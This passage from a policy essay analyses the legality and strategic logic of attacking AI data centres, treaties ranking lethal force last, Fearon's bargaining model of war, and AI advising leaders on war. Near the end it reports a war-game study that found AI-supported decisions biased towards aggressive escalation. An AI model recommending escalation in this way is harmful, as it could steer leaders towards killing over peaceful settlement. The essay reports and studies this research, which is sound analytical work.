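| 90% | 2.1 years | 5.7 years |
| 99% | 4.2 years | 11.4 years |

An attack therefore achieves much more when export controls and limits on research are working, and it cannot easily make up for their failure. If the state could buy replacements within six months, even destroying all its chips would set it back only about that long.

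### The legal tests

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids states from using or threatening force against one another. The International Court of Justice advised in 1996 that a threat to use force is unlawful if using that force would be. A public warning that parties will bomb forbidden data centres could therefore break the Charter even if no attack followed.

Article 51 makes an exception for self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Some lawyers take this literally and say the attack must have begun. Many governments also allow force against an imminent attack. They often cite the American secretary of state Daniel Webster, who wrote after British forces destroyed the steamer *Caroline* in 1837 that the need for self-defence must be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". The United States and Britain now read imminence more loosely and consider,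 among other things, whether waiting would mean losing the last good chance to prevent the attack. In 2002 the Bush administration claimed a still wider right to act against threats before they had fully formed, but most governments did not accept this claim.

Training a model is not an armed attack, so it fails the literal test. It would also nearly always fail Webster's test, since a run that lasts months leaves time for deliberation. The idea of a last good chance gives the attacker a better argument. If a finished model could cripple other countries' defences within hours, the last chance to stop it might come during training. But the attacker would still need evidence that the state training the model meant to use it this way.

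Hendrycks and Khoja argue that pursuing dominance through superintelligence can count as an act of war, and that norms will change as officials understand the danger. The law does not yet treat it that way. Israel claimed self-defence after bombing Osirak, but the Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the raid. A claim of self-defence under Article 51 would be even weaker if the danger were loss of control, because a government that built an AI it could not control might endanger everyone without planning an attack.

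A treaty could not fill this gap by giving its parties a right to bomb a state that had never joined. The Charter prevails over other treaties, and most lawyers think states cannot contract out of the ban on aggression. The law on sabotage that only corrupts files is less settled. Many governments regard a cyberattack as a use of force only if its effects resemble those of a physical attack, though a milder one may still violate the target's sovereignty.

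The UN Security Council could lawfully authorise force. It decides for itself what threatens international peace, so it could treat a forbidden AI project as a threat without waiting for an armed attack. Authorisation requires nine of the council's fifteen votes and no veto from any of the five permanent members. Russia would veto an attack on itself, and China or Russia would probably protect North Korea. The council could authorise force against a state that no permanent member wanted to defend.

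These limits apply in peacetime. When Ukraine struck Yandex's computers in October 2026, it did not need to show that they posed an imminent threat, because Russia had already invaded. It still had to aim only at military targets, which can include a data centre that the enemy's forces use.

### Targets with and without nuclear weapons

Iraq, Syria and Iran had no nuclear weapons when other states bombed them. A formula from *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) helps to show why that matters. The paper uses it for a first strike on a nuclear arsenal, but it can also describe a strike on a data centre. Let I be the cost of striking, D the damage from retaliation and π the chance that no retaliation follows. The attack is worthwhile only if its success is worth more than

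(I + (1 − π)D) ÷ π.

Suppose that a strike costs the attacker 1. A target without nuclear weapons retaliates half the time and does damage of 10 when it does, so success must be worth more than 12 to justify the strike. A nuclear-armed target retaliates only one time in ten but does damage of 1,000, so success must be worth more than 112. That is about nine times as much, even though retaliation is only a fifth as likely.

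The same paper warns that the comparison with nuclear deterrence may fail. If the first state to reach AGI dominated everyone else, waiting would not keep the others safe, and success could seem worth almost any risk. A government might attack even Russia if it believed this, but not if it expected a gradual transition.

Nuclear weapons do not protect a country from every attack. Ukraine has hit Russian bomber bases and data centres, and Russia has not responded with nuclear weapons. But those two countries were already at war, whereas an American missile attack on a Russian data centre in peacetime would start a conflict between the two largest nuclear powers.

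Governments have also held back from attacking states without nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and his co-authors recall that American officials considered attacking China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. The Kennedy administration sounded out the Soviet Union about stopping the programme and got no encouragement. The United States did not attack, and China tested its first bomb in October 1964.

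Outside states could also be the attackers. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it could neither disrupt its rivals' projects nor steal their models. An agreement that let the United States and China keep far better AI than Russia could increase that temptation. The targets could include American AI data centres overseas. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* warns that adversaries may take more interest in these sites as they multiply, and Iran has already shown that cheap drones can reach some of them.

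### Threatening violence to keep the peace

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, wrote in TIME in 2023 that countries enforcing a moratorium should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. Supporters of such a threat hope nobody will have to carry it out. They can argue that a clear warning is safer than silence, because a government that knows the limit can stay within it. They can also argue that if superintelligence might kill everyone, even a war with many deaths could be the lesser harm.

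But the threat also gives outside states new reasons to bury their chips, keep inspectors out or look for a nuclear-armed ally. And it has to come with a believable promise that states which comply will be safe, which the bombing of Iran shortly before planned talks has made harder to believe.

The threat of sabotage or attack is most credible against weak states without nuclear weapons, which are also the least likely to build superintelligence. Against Russia, it is either a bluff or creates a real risk of nuclear war. Governments that would never carry out the threat could omit it from the agreement, but a nuclear-armed state willing to accept sanctions would then know it could continue.

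## The proposal to make lethal force the least preferred way to settle conflicts

Threats to bomb a data centre are hardest to believe when the target has nuclear weapons. International agreements could instead aim for each state to rank lethal force below bargaining, arbitration, economic pressure and non-lethal measures such as disabling a rival's computers. States would keep their armies and their ability to kill, but would apply this ranking to all disputes, including those over AI and territory.

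Almost every government would already rather negotiate than fight if both brought the same result, because wars are expensive. Adopting the goal therefore has to mean accepting a somewhat worse result to avoid killing people. Suppose two states dispute an oilfield, and one of them expects to get half of it by negotiating but thinks a war would be worth 55% of it, even after subtracting the cost of fighting. A government that had adopted the goal would accept half. A government that would give up 1% of the oilfield to avoid killing people, but not 5%, has adopted only a weak form of the goal.

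Pacifism is more demanding than this proposal, because it rejects killing even in self-defence. The proposal also differs from a legal ban on war, which can forbid a government to fight without changing what it would prefer to do. A ban on particular weapons may also leave those preferences unchanged, since a country that gives up landmines can be just as ready to invade its neighbour with tanks.

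Some alternatives to lethal force can also kill. The American blockade of 2026 threatened Iran's supplies of food and medicine, and a cyberattack on a power grid could kill hospital patients. An agreement would work better if it defined lethal force by the deaths a measure is likely to cause rather than by the weapon used.

The goal has no recognised author or standard name. It resembles the rule that war must be a last resort, from the just war tradition, a long debate about when fighting is morally acceptable. In the notes to their draft treaty, Scher and colleagues accept narrow airstrikes on a forbidden AI project only after all diplomacy has failed. But a government can try everything else first by making demands it knows others will refuse, and then attack. One would have to know which bargains it turned down to tell how it really ranks lethal force.

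*TASRA* (2023), a survey of large-scale risks from AI, mentions the related idea that countries could have drones fight each other, without casualties, to find out who would win a real war. It also says that AI might conceivably reduce states' incentives to go to war, but calls this a long shot.

### Earlier attempts to put war last

In 1913 and 1914 the American secretary of state William Jennings Bryan signed about 30 treaties that came closer than most later ones to making lethal force the least preferred way to settle conflicts. The parties could still go to war, but they first had to submit their dispute to a commission and wait up to a year for its report. The League of Nations adopted a similar rule. Its members promised not to fight until three months after arbitrators, a court or the League's council had dealt with the dispute. Such delays are weak because a government that is ready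 for war may expect its enemy to be ready too by the time the delay ends.

The Kellogg-Briand Pact of 1928 renounced war "as an instrument of national policy". More than 60 states joined, including Germany, Italy and Japan. The pact had no court or penalties, and Japan invaded Manchuria three years later.

In *The Internationalists* (2017), the Yale law professors Oona Hathaway and Scott Shapiro dispute many historians' view that the pact was a naive failure. They argue that international law before 1928 let a state go to war to enforce a claim and keep the land it conquered, and that the pact removed this reward by letting other states refuse to recognise a conquest. By their count, states conquered territory about once every ten months between 1816 and 1928, but about once every four years after 1948. An average state's annual chance of losing territory this way fell from 1.33% to 0.17%.

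Critics reply that the fall came after the Second World War, not after the pact. Nuclear weapons, American alliances and growing trade could all explain it. The political scientist Stephen Walt saw no reason to think the pact had achieved anything. Dan Altman found in 2020 that attempts to conquer whole countries had become rare since 1945, but that states still seized small areas, hoping the victim would not fight for them.

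Hathaway and Shapiro's best evidence against the critics is the settlement of 1945. The victors reversed most of the conquests made since 1928 and left older ones alone, which is hard to explain if the pact meant nothing. There were large exceptions, such as the Baltic states, which the Soviet Union kept. The pact probably mattered mainly when powerful states chose to back it. States can refuse to recognise a conquest without the conqueror's consent, which is an advantage against a state outside the agreement. But the United States and the League refused to recognise Japan's conquest of Manchuria, and Japan still held it until its defeat in 1945.

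Arbitration has a similar record. In 2002 the International Court of Justice awarded the Bakassi peninsula to Cameroon. Nigeria, a much stronger country, had agreed to accept the court's judgment and faced pressure from friendly governments to do so, and it began withdrawing its troops in 2006. In 2016 a tribunal rejected most of China's claims in the South China Sea. China had refused to take part from the start, and it ignored the ruling.

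In *Optimising Peace through a Universal Global Peace Treaty*, Draper (2020) suggests a treaty, developed with Elias Carayannis and others, that would formally end the declaring of war and seek to end existing wars, including civil wars. It is also meant to prevent a pre-emptive war against a country where a superintelligence is emerging, and to stop a state from using one to dominate the world. A later version would come into force after 40 ratifications. Governments would report complaints to the UN, and the parties would track deaths in armed conflict to measure progress.

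The treaty would add little to the UN Charter's ban on force beyond a count of deaths and special attention to AI. Its supporters expect that refusing to sign would further isolate a country like North Korea, but North Korea has put up with isolation for decades. They also hope that a superintelligence would treat the treaty as evidence of what humanity values and so be less willing to fight, though this is speculation about a system nobody has built. A government that believes its rival is about to become unbeatable also has little reason to rely on the rival's signature.

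### Why states fight when a bargain would be cheaper

War destroys things that both sides want, so there should be some peaceful settlement that leaves each of them better off than fighting. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, used a simple model to ask why governments sometimes fail to reach one. States A and B are dividing a prize worth 1. If A would win a war with probability p, and war would cost the two sides a and b, then war is worth p − a to A and 1 − p − b to B. Both therefore prefer peace if A's share of the prize, x, satisfies

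p − a < x < p + b.

Suppose A would win a war with probability 0.6 and each side would lose 0.1 by fighting. War is then worth 0.5 to A and 0.3 to B, so any split that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7 is better than war for both. If machines cut the loss from fighting to 0.02 for each side, the range shrinks to between 0.58 and 0.62.

A bargain still exists, so low losses from war do not make fighting rational by themselves. But they make it much easier for other problems to prevent a bargain, as the table shows. In the second row, whichever side attacks first raises its chance of winning by 0.05. In the third, each side overestimates its own chance by 0.05.

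| Situation | A's share if war costs each side 0.1 | A's share if war costs each side 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| Both agree that A's chance is 0.6 | 0.5 to 0.7 | 0.58 to 0.62 |
| Attacking first is an advantage | 0.55 to 0.65 | No split prevents war |
| Both sides are overconfident | 0.55 to 0.65 | No split prevents war |

In this model, nearly every government already prefers some bargain to war. Fearon gives two main reasons why governments fail to find that bargain or make it last. First, they have private information about their strength and determination and an incentive to exaggerate both. Second, they may be unable to trust each other to keep a deal.

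Gartzke (1999) argues in *War Is in the Error Term* that these problems are necessary for a war between rational states but not sufficient, and compares explaining why a particular war broke out to explaining why a coin came up heads. On this view, better information and stronger promises would make wars rarer, but nobody could say which wars they had prevented.

### When one side is about to become stronger

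Advanced AI could change the balance of power quickly, and Fearon's model shows why that is dangerous even if both governments would rather avoid war. Suppose the prize is worth 1 in each of ten periods, the winner of a war keeps it for the remaining periods, and a war reduces each side's total payoff by 0.1. B's chance of winning is 0.4 now but will drop to 0.2 from the next period on, perhaps because A is about to deploy much better AI.

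If B fights now, it can expect 0.4 × 10 − 0.1 = 3.9. If it waits, A can give it at most the whole prize in the first period, worth 1. After that, A will offer only enough to stop B from fighting. A war with nine periods left would be worth 0.2 × 9 − 0.1 = 1.7 to B, so peace is worth at most 1 + 1.7 = 2.7.

If B received 0.4 of the prize in every period, B would get 4.0 and A would get 6.0, which is better for both than the 3.9 and 5.9 they would get from a war. But once A is stronger, it can gain 1.9 by demanding more. B knows this, and A has no way to commit to the original split, so B attacks now.

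This can happen even if B does not expect an attack, because B fears the peace it would have to accept later. Fearon's example is Germany in 1914, whose leaders were willing to risk a major war partly because they expected Russia to keep growing stronger. Russia could have promised to be moderate in the Balkans, but nobody could have enforced that promise once Russia had the larger army.

Making war more destructive helps little in this example. If each side loses 1 instead of 0.1 by fighting, war now is worth only 3 to B. But B's threat to fight later is also weaker, so A can offer B less, and peace is worth at most 1.8 to B. War is still better for B by 1.2, as before. B prefers peace only if the loss is above 3, which is the value of the whole prize for three periods. A nuclear war might cause a loss that large, but a war between machines probably would not.

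Limiting the change in power works better, because if B's chance fell only to one-third, peace could be worth as much to it as war. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein uses the same kind of model to study a war between people and AI systems, and recommends capping increases in AI capabilities for this reason. An agreement that stopped the United States or China from suddenly pulling far ahead could likewise make war between them less likely, even if it did not cover weapons.

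Powell (2006) shows that the same mechanism applies when states bargain over things that affect their future power. AI chips are an example. A state that gave up its chips to settle one dispute would be weaker in the next, so it might refuse a deal that looked generous.

### How AI could make war less or more likely

AI could help two governments agree on who would win a war. Programs that analyse satellite images, shipping and military spending might give both sides a similar picture of their armed forces. If this cut each side's overconfidence from 0.05 to 0.01, a bargain would again be possible even when war would do each side little harm, with A getting between 0.59 and 0.61 of the prize.

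But governments deliberately hide information about their military strength. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, an online essay that applies Fearon's model to superintelligence, notes that the Soviet Union reportedly flew the same planes past a military parade more than once to make its air force look larger. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns that more capable AI may not solve this problem by default, because governments have incentives to keep secrets even when they are able to share them. For instance, a government with secret access to a rival's air defence computers cannot prove it has that access without losing it. More openness could also backfire if it showed a rival that it was further behind than it had thought.

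Monitoring has a similar limit. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) points out that verification does not change what each side gains by breaking a promise. In the ten-period example, B would know at once under perfect monitoring that A had broken the deal, but would already be too weak to do much about it. The deal would also need a penalty of more than 1.9 for A. Inspectors can also learn military secrets, so some governments prefer an arms race to inspections.

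The leading state could try to convince other states that it will not dominate them. *Demonstrating Restraint* suggests that the United States could make public promises that would be embarrassing to break, or write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules that govern how its AI models behave. There is a loose precedent in the Cold War, when the United States sometimes designed its nuclear forces for stability rather than for the best chance of winning a war.

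The paper acknowledges that rivals might not believe such promises. The gains from domination could far outweigh any embarrassment at breaking them, a later president might want different things, and a government could retrain a model that refused to help it. The paper argues that partial reassurance might still be enough, because it only has to reduce a rival's fear until war looks worse. The rival would be unsure whether domination was possible, whether the United States would achieve it and whether it would want to use it.

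The strongest reason to expect more war is that machines could reduce its casualties and expense. FPRI's *Military Robotics Might Enable Conflict While Reducing Costs* (2019), from an American foreign policy institute, notes that American presidents have usually treated force as a last resort partly because voters react badly to casualties. If robots do the fighting, that restraint weakens. Mishra, Pandey and colleagues (2025), in *Code, Command, and Conflict*, add that autonomous weapons make threats more believable, because a state can carry them out cheaply and without a large mobilisation. This might persuade the other side to settle, but Mishra and colleagues also expect more opportunities for unintended escalation.

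So far, the fall in losses from fighting is mostly a forecast. Russia and Ukraine both use enormous numbers of drones, yet their war has killed or wounded hundreds of thousands of soldiers. Machines are more likely to reduce the losses of a strong state that attacks a weak one. If the losses from fighting fell to 0.02 for A alone, A would refuse any share below 0.58 instead of 0.5, while B would be no better able to resist.

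Faster weapons could also give an advantage to whoever attacks first. In the table, that combination leaves no workable bargain. Fearon doubts this advantage has often caused a war by itself, but he thinks it made the crisis of 1914 harder to resolve.

The results of the drone battles that *TASRA* mentions would also be hard to enforce. If A won such a battle and claimed the whole prize, B might still have a 40% chance of winning a real war. Fighting would then be worth 0.3 to B, after subtracting 0.1 for the losses of war, so B would fight instead of accepting nothing. B would give up everything only if the battle convinced it that its real chance was below 10%. Drone battles would work better as a test of strength before negotiations, with the winner getting a somewhat larger share.

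### AI in the decision to go to war

Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, “war”*, look at how existing AI could influence whether a state goes to war, whereas most of the debate on military AI concerns weapons and targeting. They describe two ways this could happen. A system could start a conflict by itself, for instance if it responds automatically to a cyberattack or if two unmanned submarines react to each other. Or a system could advise leaders by predicting what an enemy will do and recommending a response.

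According to the American treasury secretary, the Shenzhen understanding is that no major military operation should begin without a human involved. That would rule out an AI system starting one on its own, but it would still allow a president to approve the system's recommendation after reading it for a minute.

Erskine and Miller expect this kind of advice to spread soon. In 2024 Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI all agreed to supply their models for American defence work, and Anthropic's partner Palantir promised that the models would help officials make decisions. Erskine and Miller worry that leaders will mistake fluent answers for careful judgement and feel less responsible for the result. They argue that language models only imitate reasoning, which many researchers dispute. But their warning does not depend on this, because leaders may defer just as readily to a system that does reason well.

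Prediction is already useful in some settings. American special forces tested a program called Raven Sentry in Afghanistan between 2019 and 2021, and it reportedly predicted insurgent attacks with about 70% accuracy. Insurgents attacked often enough to leave plenty of data, but wars between states are rare and differ greatly from one another, so there is far less data for predicting them.

Renic (2026), in *AI-optimized violence and the suffocation of moral and political wisdom*, examines two judgements that leaders might hand over to AI: how likely a war is to succeed, and how likely a limited strike is to escalate. People have a poor record with both, and Renic doubts that AI will do much better, because morale, will and luck are hard to measure. American officials in Vietnam, for example, relied on counts of enemy dead and misjudged how long North Vietnam would go on fighting. Another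 reason for doubt is that someone first has to decide what success means. For Ukraine, it could mean recovering Crimea or simply surviving as a state, and the odds of each are very different.

AI advice on limited strikes may do more to weaken the ranking of lethal force as the least preferred option than advice on full-scale war, since leaders are more likely to use it. A program that puts a strike's chance of success at 95% and its chance of escalation at 3% makes killing look like an ordinary policy option. If those estimates were right for each of ten strikes, the chance of at least one escalation would be about 26%.

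Researchers have begun to study how AI models behave in such crises. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), advanced models play the leaders of two nuclear-armed states. One state has 1,944 warheads but only 16 army divisions, while the other has 347 warheads and 140 divisions. The first may therefore be tempted to escalate to nuclear weapons, and the second to fight a conventional war. The paper describes the models' reasoning as sophisticated, but sophisticated reasoning does not guarantee restraint. Peter Quaranto, writing for the Kroc Institute at the University of Notre Dame, cites a study of AI-supported war games that found a bias towards aggressive escalation.

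A simulated crisis is weak evidence of what a real government would do, because nobody dies in it and a model may treat it as a game to win. But such simulations could be a good way to test how a model ranks lethal force against other options. Researchers could offer a model a peaceful settlement, gradually worsen the terms, and record the point at which the model recommends lethal force. Two governments could agree to run this test on any system that advises their leaders, although neither could be sure that the other had submitted the system it used.

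### Russia's invasion of Ukraine

Russia tried other methods before it invaded Ukraine in February 2022. For years it had used gas supplies and cyberattacks to pressure the country. In December 2021 it published draft treaties that would have kept Ukraine out of NATO and moved the alliance's forces back to where they had been in 1997. Russia could therefore describe the invasion as a last resort. But its terms were so demanding that their rejection is little evidence of whether it preferred a reasonable bargain to war.

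Overconfidence explains part of Russia's decision to invade. Renic notes that both Russian and Western experts expected a quick Russian victory. If Russia put its chance of winning at 95% and the cost of war at 0.02 of what was in dispute, it would have refused any share below 0.93. If Ukraine gave itself a 30% chance and expected a cost of 0.1, it would not have given up more than 0.8, so no bargain could have satisfied both. Better forecasts might have helped, but only if Vladimir Putin had believed them. The American company Rhombus Power says its software predicted the invasion four months ahead, but warning the victim does not correct the attacker's optimism.

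Both sides knew by the summer of 2022 that Russia could not win quickly, so distrust explains the years of war that followed better than ignorance does. Russia had promised in 1994 to respect Ukraine's borders and broke that promise in 2014. At talks in the spring of 2022, Ukraine offered to stay neutral if other countries guaranteed its security. Russia wanted to be one of the guarantors and to require that all of them agree before acting, which would have let it veto help for Ukraine if it attacked again. The essay on AI and war argues that if Ukraine gives up land for a ceasefire without strong guarantees, Russia can later try to take more.

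If the Russian government had ranked lethal force last, it might have settled for a neutral Ukraine or for less influence in Kyiv. But nobody could make it adopt that ranking. The threat of sanctions made war less attractive, but not enough to deter it, and a treaty committing Russia to prefer peaceful methods would have depended on compliance by the same government that broke its earlier promises.

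### When territory or survival matters more than any cost

The costs in Fearon's model are relative to the value of the prize. If a war would cost a government $100 billion and it values a territory at $1 trillion, the relative cost is 0.1. If it values the territory at $5 trillion, the relative cost is 0.02, the same as if machines had cut the war's cost to a fifth. A government that puts territory above any cost behaves as if war were free, so higher costs will not deter it. It will accept only a bargain that gives it at least as much as it expects to win by fighting.

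Such a bargain might still exist if the two sides could divide the territory or trade it for something else. Fearon doubts claims that a dispute is indivisible, and notes that Russia sold Alaska to the United States in the nineteenth century. But he acknowledges that nationalism has made such deals much harder. A Chinese leader who accepted money to give up the claim to Taiwan might not stay in power for long.

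Survival is even harder to trade, because a government that has lost power cannot enjoy what it received in return. Kim Jong Un has little reason to accept any settlement that he thinks could end his rule. Other states can make war less likely by keeping his survival out of the dispute, for example by asking for limits on AI chips and promising not to attack or overthrow him. He would have to believe the promise, though, and the strikes on Iran give him a reason to doubt it.

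States that adopt the ranking can become easier to exploit, because a government that strongly dislikes using lethal force acts as if war cost it more. If this raises B's cost from 0.1 to 0.3, B will accept as little as 0.1 of the prize to avoid fighting. A, which has not adopted the ranking, can then demand 0.9 instead of 0.7. If both sides adopt it, any split that gives A between 0.3 and 0.9 will keep the peace, and neither side has an obvious advantage.

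Other countries could protect B by punishing A whenever it took more than 0.7, but A would have to lose more than 0.2 from the penalty. Imposing a penalty that large on Russia would probably require China's help. B could instead keep strong defences and make clear that it ranks lethal force last when it wants something from others, but not when another country invades. Finland, Poland and the Baltic states acted on similar reasoning when they left the Mine Ban Treaty.
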